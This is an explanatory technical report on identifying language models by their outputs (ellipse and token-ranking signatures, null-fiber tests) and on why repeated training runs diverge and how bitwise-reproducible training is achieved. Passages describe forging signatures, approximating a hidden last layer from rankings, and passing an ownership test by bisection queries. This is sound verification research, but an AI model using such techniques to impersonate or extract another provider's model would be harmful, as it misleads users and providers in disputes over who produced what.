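The ellipse also has to stay secret, since anyone who can check an output against it can also construct outputs that pass. Finlayson and colleagues compare this scheme to a message authentication code, for which the sender and the verifier share a key. They imagine a law that requires providers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check. But someone could collect genuine outputs for separate tokens and combine them into a text the model never wrote. A provider could also replace everything before the last layers without changing the ellipse.

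### Which rankings are possible

Few providers still reveal token probabilities, so *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order in which a model ranks its tokens.

Most orders of the tokens by score are impossible for any given model. For example, a model with three tokens, A, B and C, and a width of one might have last-layer weights of 1, 2 and 3. A hidden state h then gives scores of h, 2h and 3h. From highest score to lowest, the order is C, B, A if h is positive and A, B, C if h is negative. The other four orders can't occur. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and a width of 512, the number of conceivable orders has about 215,000 digits, but the number the model can produce has at most about 4,800 digits.

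To check a ranking r against a matrix W, the verifier tests whether some hidden state h would put the scores W · h in that order. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 rankings from a late checkpoint of Pythia-70M and checked them against other models. None of those models could have produced any of the full rankings, even one that was a single training step away from the checkpoint, with no weight differing by more than 0.00012.

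The signature depends only on the last layer's matrix, so the paper's conclusion that any change to the weights changes the signature completely is too strong. Fine-tuning that leaves this matrix alone doesn't affect the signature, however much it changes the model's behavior. Some changes to the matrix don't affect the signature either. For example, doubling all of the matrix's weights doubles every score and preserves every ranking. The experiment does show that ordinary training of the last layer changes the signature almost immediately.

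### How hard is it to fit a matrix to rankings?

To forge this signature, an attacker would have to find a matrix that allows the same rankings. Finlayson and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as a problem about swapping neighbors in a list. If a model has a width of two and we slowly turn its hidden state through half a circle, the ranking changes by one swap of neighboring tokens at a time. With three tokens, the sequence might be

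123 → 132 → 312 → 321.

Each pair of tokens swaps places exactly once. With five or more tokens, some sequences of rankings follow this rule even though no matrix produces them. Earlier work proved that telling these sequences apart from the ones a matrix can produce is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This makes the problem ∃ℝ-complete, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP. An efficient way to fit a matrix to any set of rankings would therefore also solve every problem in NP efficiently.

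The proof covers the worst case, but security, as with one-way functions, depends on how hard the problem is on average, which nobody knows. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim cryptographic security, so "unforgeable" in their title is stronger than what they prove. They also tried to fit small random matrices by gradient descent. Three of five attempts succeeded with 48 rankings, and attempts with more than 50 generally failed. None of the successful matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original.

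An attacker can still get an approximate copy of the last layer even if the provider hides the probabilities. With enough full rankings, the method of Carlini and colleagues works on the tokens' positions almost as it does on their scores, and reveals the width and roughly the right plane. But the copy was much too rough to reproduce the signature, and a provider can make it rougher by showing only the top of each ranking. For Pythia-70M, the first 370 tokens were enough to rule out a sister model in half the cases, while the attack needed about 16,000 to get closer to the real matrix than the sister model's matrix is.

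### Forging outputs and forging parameters

Finlayson and colleagues define forgery differently for the two signatures. For the ellipse, it means producing a new output that passes the check, while for rankings it means producing new parameters that impose the same constraints as the original ones. An attacker who can forge the parameters can use them to forge outputs, but forging an output may not require the parameters. The hardness proof for rankings therefore doesn't rule out fake rankings, and the 2026 paper describes forging outputs as an open question for both signatures.

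It is easy to fake an output by reversing a real one. Reversing a full ranking gives another possible ranking, because replacing h with −h reverses the order of the scores. Likewise, if a model applies no shift β after normalizing, negating ℓ gives another point on its ellipse. These fakes put the least likely token first, so they would hardly convince anyone who read the text, but they pass the mathematical check. A claim about forged outputs therefore has to specify which outputs count.

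The relevant definition depends on the dispute. If someone posts a file and claims that it contains the leaked weights of a secret model, the threat is forged parameters. If the official service produces rankings that the file's last layer cannot produce, the file is not that model. If the last layer can produce all of them, the person who posted the file probably had access to the real last layer, although the other layers could be anything. When a user and a provider disagree about who produced a harmful answer, the threat is forged outputs.

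Checking the two signatures also requires different kinds of access. The ellipse check requires log-probabilities for at least d tokens at one step. In 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models. Checking a ranking requires no probabilities, but the ranking has to be long. Finlayson and colleagues needed the first 2,481 tokens to distinguish Olmo 3 8B from its fine-tuned Instruct version. If a service lets users ban tokens, a user can recover a ranking by repeatedly asking for the most likely token and then banning it. At one token per query, a single ranking of that length would take 2,481 queries.

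### Changes that a model ignores

Another way to identify a model is to look for changes to the input that leave its output the same. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (Bradshaw, 2026) calls the set of such changes a null fiber. Suppose one model computes x₁ + 2x₂ and another computes 2x₁ + x₂. Rotating the input (3, 4) to (1.4, 4.8) leaves the first model's output at 11 but changes the second model's output from 10 to 7.6, so a rotation chosen to preserve the first model's output can distinguish it from the second.

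In the proposed test, a verifier who can run the model chooses an input. The person who claims to have the model replies with a rotated version of that input that gives the same output. Someone with the weights can calculate a suitable rotation from the model's gradients, using about as much computation as running the model ten times.

Bradshaw trained two networks, identical except for their seeds, to predict the energy of molecules from the positions of their atoms. Rotations calculated for one network typically changed its own prediction by about 10⁻¹² electronvolts and the other network's by about 400 electronvolts. In 1,000 simulated tests, the right network passed 99.2 percent of the time and the wrong one passed 3.1 percent of the time. Most of the false matches involved very small rotations, which a verifier could exclude.

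These networks were unusually easy to tell apart because they were inaccurate. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so a perfect model would predict the same energy after every rotation, and this test couldn't distinguish two perfect models. Bradshaw's networks were wrong by more than 300 electronvolts on average, and he deliberately chose a design that doesn't enforce this symmetry. The test is also weaker for classifiers. On images of digits, a rotation that preserved one classifier's label also preserved the other's 76 percent of the time.

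A correct reply doesn't prove that someone has the weights. Bradshaw estimates how much work cheating would take by assuming that the cheater tries rotations at random, and in his experiment the best of 10,000 random rotations still missed by 0.19 electronvolts. But a cheater who can query the model and see its numerical outputs can find one rotation whose prediction is too high and another whose prediction is too low, then repeatedly halve the interval between them. Starting from a gap of 100 electronvolts, about 14 queries would typically be enough to get within the test's tolerance of 0.01.

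## Does training again with the same data and code give the same model?

Training a network twice with the same data and code usually produces two models that are about equally good but have different weights. If the seeds differ, the runs start from different random weights and use the data in a different order. But the weights often differ even when every seed is the same, because the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most training don't always add numbers in the same order. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the sum. The differences are tiny at first, but training can enlarge them.

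### What the seeds control

Random number generators set the starting weights and the order of the data. Many training recipes also use them to alter the examples, for instance by flipping photographs from left to right, and some use them to choose which neurons to switch off at each step, a technique called dropout. All these choices will be the same if training uses the same seeds.

A program may contain several random number generators, and failing to seed one is enough to get a different run. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) set three seeds to make their random numbers repeat. When they computed the standard deviation of 100 random numbers on a GPU, the result still varied between runs. They attributed this to the order in which the GPU added the numbers.

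A random seed doesn't control the order in which a GPU adds numbers. In one test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that variation in this order changed the output of a single operation by 0.003 percent. They used cuDNN, a popular library of GPU operations. Developers can switch off the variation in cuDNN, but this makes it about 15 percent slower.

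### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit number keeps only 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, the numbers that a computer can store in this format are 8 apart. As a result,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1,

but

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0.

In the second calculation, the exact value inside the parentheses is −99,999,999. The computer rounds it to the nearest multiple of 8, which is −100,000,000, so the 1 disappears. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition (the rounded kind that computers use) is not associative, which means that grouping the numbers differently can change the sum.

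Reordering usually has a much smaller effect than in this example. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) added a million random 64-bit numbers in two different orders. In the examples they list, the two sums differed by less than 10⁻¹².

Rounding to a shorter format can enlarge such a difference. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding the last two numbers in the opposite order changes the 32-bit sum by about 0.000002. Rounding both sums to 16 bits gives 23.375 and 23.390625, a difference about 8,000 times larger. This happens because one sum is exactly midway between these two values and rounds down, while the other is just above the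 midpoint and rounds up.

### What changes the order

A GPU adds up a long list of numbers by dividing it among many threads, which work in parallel, and then combining their partial sums. The way it divides the list can change the result. Suppose the list is

100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000, 1,

whose exact sum is 2. A single thread working from left to right gets 1, because it loses the first 1 to rounding. If one thread adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, both lose their 1 and the total is 0. If one thread takes the first and third numbers and the other takes the second and fourth, their partial sums are 0 and 2, and the total is correct.

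Thread timing can change the order of additions from one run to the next. With a method called atomic addition, each thread adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on when each thread finishes. This also happens on ordinary processors, where Shanmugavelu and colleagues added up the same list ten times using parallel threads in no fixed order and got five different totals. When they enforced the order, all ten totals were the same. Timing matters only if it affects the order. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that a GPU can load data earlier or later without changing the result, as long as each number still enters the same sum at the same point.

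The choice of kernel can also change the rounding. A kernel is the program that a GPU runs for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and different kernels for the same operation may divide the work differently. Some software times several kernels and keeps the fastest, so a small timing difference can make it pick one that adds numbers in a different order. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a kernel based on the dimensions of the matrices, so changing the batch size can change the rounding. According to Yang and colleagues, a driver update can also change the last bits of a result, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code when the program loads.

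Different types of GPU have different numbers and sizes of computing units, so the software divides the work differently on each. Srivastava and colleagues trained networks on three types of Nvidia GPU and got different results, even with the same software version, the same seed and the library's deterministic settings. Such settings can make runs repeatable on one type of GPU without making the results match across types.

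The number of GPUs matters because they typically split each batch between them and then add up their gradients. With eight examples on two GPUs, the sum is (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) + (g₅ + g₆ + g₇ + g₈), where each g is the gradient for one example. With four GPUs, it becomes (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄) + (g₅ + g₆) + (g₇ + g₈). Olmo 3's move from 512 to 1,024 processors during training presumably regrouped its sums in this way. Shanmugavelu and colleagues add that communication between chips can introduce further variation while a program runs.

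### Runs with every seed fixed

Most of the direct evidence on fixed seeds dates from 2020 to 2024 and comes from small networks. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a network 1,000 times from identical inputs to sort 2,708 scientific publications into seven classes, with ten passes through the data each time. No two runs produced the same weights, even though only one of the network's operations could add numbers in a varying order.

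These models were never identical bit for bit, but they computed almost the same function. Their losses were similar, and their outputs differed by about four parts in a million on average. Each run took less than a second, however, so the differences had little time to grow. When the researchers replaced the one varying operation with a deterministic version, the outputs didn't differ at all.

Morin and Willetts trained a much larger image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. Each run made 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 photographs. The standard deviation of test accuracy with the same seeds was 74 percent of that with different seeds. They conclude that GPU nondeterminism accounts for most of the variation between runs. The ratio doesn't show that, because the effects of different sources don't add up, so the variation can't be divided into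 shares.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared training on CPUs and GPUs. With all randomness removed from training, five runs on a CPU produced models that agreed on every prediction. On a GPU, the weights diverged within 100 steps, and the final models disagreed on a significant number of predictions.

This kind of variation also makes it harder to guess a secret model's seed. If the training run doesn't repeat exactly, even the correct seed gives weights with a different hash, so the guesser will wrongly reject it.

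### Why tiny differences grow

Suppose a network has a single weight θ, and its loss is

L(θ) = (θ² − 1)² / 4.

The loss is zero at θ = 1 and at θ = −1, and there is a hump between them with its top at 0. The gradient is θ³ − θ, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 is

θ(new) = θ − 0.1 · (θ³ − θ).

Close to 0, θ³ is negligible and each step multiplies θ by about 1.1. If one run starts at 0.00000001 and another at −0.00000001, the gap between them grows by about 10 percent per step at first. After 250 steps, one run is almost at 1 and the other almost at −1, and both have nearly zero loss.

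Once two runs are in the same valley, their differences shrink. Near θ = 1, each step multiplies the distance from 1 by about 0.8. So whether a small change matters depends on when in training it happens.

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier deterministically on CIFAR-10. They then changed the last bit of one first-layer weight's starting value, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and trained again with everything else the same. After one pass through the data, the two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, one model was 41.3 percent accurate and the other 30.9 percent. At the end of training, both were about 90 percent accurate.

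They also tried this on linear models, which have no hidden layers and whose loss has only one valley. Changing one bit didn't change any test predictions. Adding one hidden layer made the results unstable.

More recently, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, investigated when in training a network is most sensitive. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, slightly changed the weights of one, and finished training both with identical data and random choices. To find out whether the copies had ended up in different valleys, they measured the loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights θ and θ′. The barrier between them is the largest value of

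L(α · θ + (1 − α) · θ′) − α · L(θ) − (1 − α) · L(θ′)

for any α between 0 and 1. For the one-weight network with runs at 1 and −1, the halfway point is 0, where the loss is 0.25, so the barrier is 0.25.

For a ResNet-20 classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. Making the same change 0.5 percent of the way through training (about 125 steps) had a much smaller effect. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10 percent of the size of the network's starting weights, produced any barrier. Using a wider and shallower network or raising the learning rate more slowly at the start reduced the sensitivity, but even combining the two did not remove it at the start of training.

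Summers and Dinneen had found a longer sensitive period. They trained their networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let one source of randomness vary. The final accuracies varied almost as much as when that source varied from the beginning. The two results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once, while Summers and Dinneen allowed new differences at every later step. GPU rounding also introduces differences throughout training, so Summers and Dinneen's experiment is closer to an ordinary repeated run in that respect.

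The one-weight example shows how two runs can separate, but real networks don't follow it closely. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth, like the example's steady 10 percent per step, and didn't find it in the distance between weights or in the barriers. They leave open what determines the actual rate.

Fine-tuned networks are much less sensitive than networks trained from random weights, but longer pre-training (the training before fine-tuning) doesn't always reduce sensitivity further. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model BERT, the one with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the tasks.

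### Why the sources have similar effects

Summers and Dinneen also measured each source of variation separately. They trained the 14-layer classifier 100 times for each row of this table, changing only what the row names:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
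| Random changes to the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU operations (cuDNN) | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of the above | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| Last bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the first four sources added up like independent errors, varying them all would give a standard deviation of about 0.47 points instead of 0.26. Summers and Dinneen explain that each source only has to start the divergence, which the instability of training then amplifies. Drawing all new starting weights therefore has hardly more effect than changing one bit. The same held for a larger classifier on ImageNet and for a small language model, whose runs disagreed on 17.7 percent of predictions after a one-bit change and on 17.4 percent when everything varied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the one-bit change had less effect than varying everything, with 0.30 percent disagreement against 0.56 percent.

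This may be why earlier studies disagreed about which source matters most. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, notes that two found the starting weights more important than the order of the data, while another found the reverse. He reproduced the one-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on models with 300 million weights, trained five times for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. These figures are consistent with either source alone producing most of the variation, but they are weak evidence because a standard deviation calculated from five runs is uncertain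 by about a third.

How much two trained networks disagree can depend on their design and how long they train. *ConwayNet* (2026) compares pairs of small image classifiers that started from nearly identical weights and learned from data in which half the labels were random. After 30 passes through the data, pairs of ordinary networks disagreed on 2.3 to 3.1 percent of test images, while pairs of networks in which neurons inhibit their neighbors disagreed on 0.03 to 0.14 percent. In a pilot with three pairs, disagreement between the ordinary networks rose to 25.7 percent after 100 passes, as they memorized the wrong labels. Disagreement between the networks with inhibition stayed below 0.2 percent.

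### Equal scores, different answers

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the runs in the table disagreed on roughly 1,070 of them. Yet the standard deviation of their accuracy was only about 25 images. Two models can disagree this often and still get similar scores because each is right about equally often on the images that only one of them classifies correctly.

Jordan measured how the errors vary between runs by training 60,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The classifiers averaged 94.42 percent accuracy. One image got the correct label in 36.2 percent of the runs and another in 60.7 percent. If these results were independent of each other, 21.97 percent of the runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83 percent. In each new training run, each image behaves as if it has its own fixed probability of being labeled correctly, independent of the other images.

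If a run has probability ε_i of getting image i wrong, and there are n images, the variance of the accuracy is

(1 / n²) · Σ ε_i · (1 − ε_i).

For Jordan's networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and he measured 0.149. The prediction works only for fully trained networks. After shorter training, some runs really are better than others, so their errors are not independent.

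The same reasoning connects accuracy with disagreement. The chance that exactly one of two runs gets image i right is 2 · ε_i · (1 − ε_i). If D is the average of this over all images, the standard deviation of the accuracy is

√(D / 2n).

With D at 10.7 percent and n at 10,000, the result is 0.23 percentage points, close to the values that Summers and Dinneen measured. The 10.7 percent slightly overstates D, because it includes images on which both runs are wrong but give different answers. With a larger test set, the accuracies would vary less, but the models would still disagree on the same share of images.

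Even the remaining differences in accuracy are mostly luck. Jordan split the test images into two halves and selected the quarter of runs that scored best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points. Repeated training therefore produced models that were almost equally accurate on new images of the same kind. When the test images came from a different source than the training images, some runs were noticeably better than others.

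Language models show the same contrast between scores and answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that models of the same size, trained with different seeds, gave to multiple-choice questions. They used a measure called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On two of the tests, ARC (Easy) and SciQ, the models' kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two models would agree on 25 percent of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 percent.

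Sometimes the seed also affects a model's overall skill. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million weights, scored unusually low, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. No run at the four smaller sizes stood out in this way. Van der Wal and colleagues varied the starting weights and the data order together, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the bad runs. It also can't show how often bad runs would occur in models much larger than these, and it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, since no two runs had the same seeds.

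### Can aligning the neurons make two runs match?

The distance between two sets of weights can exaggerate how different two networks are. The original toy network has the weights 2, −1, 3 and 5, while the version with its neurons swapped has −1, 2, 5 and 3. The distance between them is

√(3² + 3² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 5.1,

although they compute the same function. There is also a barrier between them. Averaging the two files gives 0.5, 0.5, 4 and 4, and this network outputs 16 for x = 4, where both originals output 24. If we first put the neurons in the same order, the distance drops to zero and the barrier disappears.

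Kwok and colleagues tested whether neuron reordering explains the differences between their runs. They used an algorithm to reorder one network's neurons so that its weights matched the other's as closely as possible, but this did not lower the barriers. They acknowledge that a better algorithm might succeed, though earlier studies had found that the same approach somewhat lowers barriers between networks with different random starting weights. The networks' internal activity also differed, in a comparison that isn't affected by neuron order.

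Two models that give different labels to a tenth of the test images can't be reordered copies of each other, because reordered copies give the same answers apart from occasional rounding effects.

Alignment doesn't remove most of the distance between weights either. Kwok and colleagues leave that distance out of their results because, according to other work, alignment generally doesn't reduce it much. Piven and colleagues trained small classifiers from different seeds, and these also remained far from identical after alignment.

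Two models trained from the same initial weights should still both match those weights in the *SeedPrints* test, so a match could not show which run produced a given model.

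## Can training be made to repeat exactly?

Developers can make a training run repeat bit for bit, but they have to remove every rounding difference between the two runs. How hard that is depends on the hardware. On the same machines, the GPUs only need to add their numbers in the same order. If the number or arrangement of GPUs changes, the software has to keep that order while dividing the work differently. Chips from another maker may round differently even when they add in the same order.

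*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls a computation deterministic if it repeats on the same machine and reproducible if different hardware gives the same bits. Standard tools usually offer only determinism. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode that replaces operations whose results vary and stops with an error if it has no replacement. Yang and colleagues point out that this mode's guarantee covers only one release of PyTorch on one platform.

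### Adding in a fixed order

A training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. In the backward pass of attention, part of each token's gradient is a sum over all the tokens it drew information from. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, divides those tokens among the GPU's computing units, which add their shares to the same sums. Normally each unit adds its share as soon as that share is ready, so the order of addition varies. In deterministic mode, the units add their shares in a fixed order.

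Taking turns is slow because the units have to wait for each other. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lowers the throughput of attention's backward pass by up to 37.9 percent. The DASH method reduces the waiting by changing what each unit works on first. Suppose units A and B both have to add to the gradients of tokens 1 and 2. If both start with token 1, B has to wait until A has added its share. If B starts with token 2 instead, A adds first for token 1, B adds first for token 2, and neither has to wait. Each sum still has a fixed order, so the result repeats exactly.

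In most language models, tokens draw information only from themselves and earlier tokens, so some units have more work than others. Qiang and colleagues even this out by pairing large shares with small ones. In their simplified model, a GPU has n units, each of which needs time c to compute a contribution and time r to add it. For m attention heads, the standard deterministic schedule takes about

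m · n · (c + r) + (n − 1) · r,

and the best one takes

m · (n + 1) · (c + r) / 2.

With 4 units, 8 heads, c = 3 and r = 1, the total falls from 131 to 80.

The gains on real GPUs were smaller, because the units need time to signal each other and can run out of fast memory. The new schedules made the backward pass at most 1.28 times as fast as the old deterministic mode, and they sped up a whole transformer layer by about 5 percent on average. Even if the largest speedup applied to the case that determinism slows most, the backward pass would reach only about 80 percent of its normal speed. Making other operations deterministic slows them less. Matrix multiplications, for example, rarely need to split a sum between units when the batches are large.

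### What DeepSeek claims

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 language models, describes deterministic software for both training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". In attention's backward pass, each computing unit adds into its own storage area, and a later operation combines the areas in a fixed order. V4 sends each token to only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts. When several GPUs sent tokens to the same expert, their timing could affect the order of later sums. DeepSeek now works out the order in advance and gives each GPU its own area for the tokens it sends.

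DeepSeek also made the calculations batch-invariant, so a token's result doesn't depend on its position in the batch. The company replaced Nvidia's cuBLAS, which can't guarantee this, with its own matrix library. For attention, it wrote two programs, one that handles a text on a single computing unit and one that spreads it over several, and made both add numbers in the same order.

Batch invariance is useful in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on answers it generates itself, so an exact repeat has to regenerate every one of them. DeepSeek's other main reason for determinism is debugging. If the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can repeat the same steps and look for the numerical cause.

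Exact repeats on the same machines plausibly add very little overhead. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a reported overhead of only 2 percent for deterministic training with Megatron Core, an Nvidia library. But DeepSeek says it aims to match bits between its own training and inference programs, which is easier than matching them across chip makers. It tested one communication method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but reports only a speedup from those tests. It also rounds some gradients up or down at random, so an exact repeat needs the same random numbers.

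Outsiders can't easily check the claim by repeating the run. According to Donaghy and colleagues, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but only partly discloses the data and methods.

### Following another GPU's rounding

Exact repetition can add much more overhead when the type of GPU changes. EasyScale is a 2023 system for training on a varying number of Nvidia GPUs. According to Rhyner and colleagues, its developers reported an overhead below 1 percent in general but 236 percent when image networks trained across different GPU types.

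Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add in its preferred order and correct the differences afterwards. Their method works as follows:

1. The original run computes each layer's results with 64-bit numbers and rounds them to 32 bits. Rounding removes most differences, because they affect only the last digits of the 64-bit values.
2. When a value lies near the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, another GPU might round it the other way. The original run therefore records whether it rounded up or down.
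3. The repeat run does the same calculation and follows the record wherever its own rounding disagrees.

For values far from a midpoint, the record has to contain "ignore" instead of a rounding direction, because following a direction could create a mismatch. Suppose we round to whole numbers. If the original GPU computes 2.499 and the other computes 2.501, ordinary rounding gives 2 and 3, and the instruction "down" correctly changes the 3 to a 2. But if they compute 3.001 and 2.999, ordinary rounding gives 3 on both, and following the original's "down" would turn 2.999 into 2.

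Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They used three types of Nvidia GPU, and for every pair of types the repeat produced exactly the same weights. The original run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the repeat took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. They left training on several GPUs at once for future work.

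Even after compression, the records for one training step of ResNet-50 took up 96 megabytes. At that rate, 100 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 64 would produce about 7.5 terabytes, roughly 80,000 times the size of the finished weight file.

Hardly any of this information is necessary. In each step, the repeat changed its rounding only about 25 times, out of roughly 456 million recorded decisions. Listing just those 25, with their positions and directions, would take less than 100 bytes. But which decisions matter depends on the GPU that repeats the run, so it is hard to know during the original run which ones to keep. Rounding away five more bits removed the need for corrections in both tests without reducing accuracy, but it slowed training. A value could still fall close enough to a midpoint to cause a mismatch.

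### The Open-1B run

Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of computers owned by different people, took a stricter approach for its language model Open-1B. Its software library, RepOps, does the same arithmetic on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. Fixing the order of addition is only part of this:

- Some chips compute a · b + c in one operation and round once, while others also round the product. With two significant digits, 1.1 · 1.1 − 1.2 is 0.01 if we round once, but 0 if we first round 1.21 to 1.2. RepOps always rounds twice.
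- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, and other chips normally keep them. RepOps sets them to zero everywhere.
- To compute an average, some chips divide and others multiply by a rounded reciprocal, which can change the last bit. Gensyn's software always multiplies.
- Different chips produce different random numbers from the same seed. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

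The order of the data also has to stay the same when the number of GPUs changes. For Open-1B, the seed and the list of data files determine one stream of text, which the software cuts into numbered windows. With R GPUs, each GPU takes every R-th window. Changing R therefore changes which GPU reads a window, but not which windows belong to each training step.

The cluster had six servers with eight GPUs each. Each server added its eight gradients one after another, giving the sums s₁ to s₆, and the cluster combined them as

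((s₁ + s₂) + (s₃ + s₄)) + (s₅ + s₆).

One computer can replay a step by doing the work of the 48 GPUs in turn and adding the gradients in this order.

Donaghy and colleagues trained the model, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days. Engineering problems split it into seven segments. After each restart from an earlier checkpoint, the team repeated some steps and compared the new hashes with the original ones.

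Gensyn released the final weights, all the pre-training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, the training and evaluation code, and a program for replaying steps. It also released hashes for each step, covering the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state. The optimizer turns gradients into weight changes, and the one used here keeps two running averages for every weight. With those averages included, each checkpoint takes up about 16 gigabytes, and all the checkpoints together take up about 13 terabytes.

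Anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and compare the result with the published hash. Judging by the speed of one eight-GPU server, a typical step would take about 15 minutes on a single H100, and the whole run about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many people to check different steps. An auditor checking a step between two checkpoints would presumably have to replay all the steps since the earlier checkpoint.

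Rhyner and colleagues point out that Gensyn claims the method works for any number of devices but has not reported replaying a run on a different number. An auditor also needs RepOps, or an exact equivalent, to get the same bits, and Gensyn calls RepOps proprietary.

The run was also slow. On six servers, Gensyn's software processed 217,500 tokens per second, 5.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch training, which processed about 1,136,000. On one server, it was 6.8 times slower. These figures exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing, as in the actual run, six servers processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch.

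The comparison favors RepOps, because Open-1B did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and the PyTorch version used 16-bit ones. When both used 16-bit numbers, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on one server. The 8-bit arithmetic also affected training, and by the end the two versions' losses differed by about 0.2. Partly because of the slowdown, Gensyn trained Open-1B on only a tenth as many tokens as the comparable OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B's average benchmark score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B after pre-training.

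### Sums that don't depend on order

Some low-precision calculations can give different results on chips from different makers even when the order of additions is fixed, because the chips round intermediate results differently. Rhyner and colleagues solve this by rounding only after a sum is complete. The exact sum is the same in any order, so every chip that rounds it correctly gets the same bits.

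The CertiSum method uses a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Each number is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, multiplied by a power of two, called the scale, that it shares with 31 others. If all the scales are equal, every number is a whole number between −12 and 12 when measured in units of half the scale. The product of two such whole numbers is at most 144, and 4,096 products add up to at most 589,824. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, so no intermediate result needs rounding. When the scales differ widely, the whole numbers are larger and the sum may exceed this limit.

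CertiSum checks the limit without examining every product. For two rows of whole numbers a and b, it uses the bound

Σ |a_k · b_k| ≤ min(L_a · M_b, M_a · L_b, √(Q_a · Q_b)),

where L is the sum of a row's absolute values, M the largest of them and Q the sum of their squares. For a = (3, −2, 1) and b = (4, 1, 6), the left side is 12 + 2 + 6 = 20. The three bounds are 36, 33 and about 27.2, all far below 2^24, so the GPU's ordinary result must be exact. The GPU needs to compute L, M and Q only once per row and can reuse them for every sum that involves the row.

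If the bound is too high, CertiSum tries tighter bounds and then, if necessary, recalculates the sum with wider numbers. In a test on educational web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2 percent of matrix multiplication results. But for attention and nearly all weight gradients, CertiSum goes straight to the exact calculation, which takes more computation.

The method also has to work when several GPUs split a calculation. CertiSum groups numbers under a shared scale by their positions in the whole matrix, so dividing the matrix among GPUs doesn't change how the numbers round to 4 bits. The GPUs then combine their partial sums without rounding.

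Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 8 billion weights, for 200 further steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs. With CertiSum, the losses on the two matched bit for bit at every step, and the final weights had the same hash. With AMD's and Nvidia's own 4-bit software, the losses differed from the first step onward, by up to 13 percent on web text and 20 percent on code. In another test, on AMD GPUs only, the team changed the number and arrangement of GPUs every 40 steps. CertiSum still gave the same results as a single GPU, while a version without exact sums diverged right after the first change.

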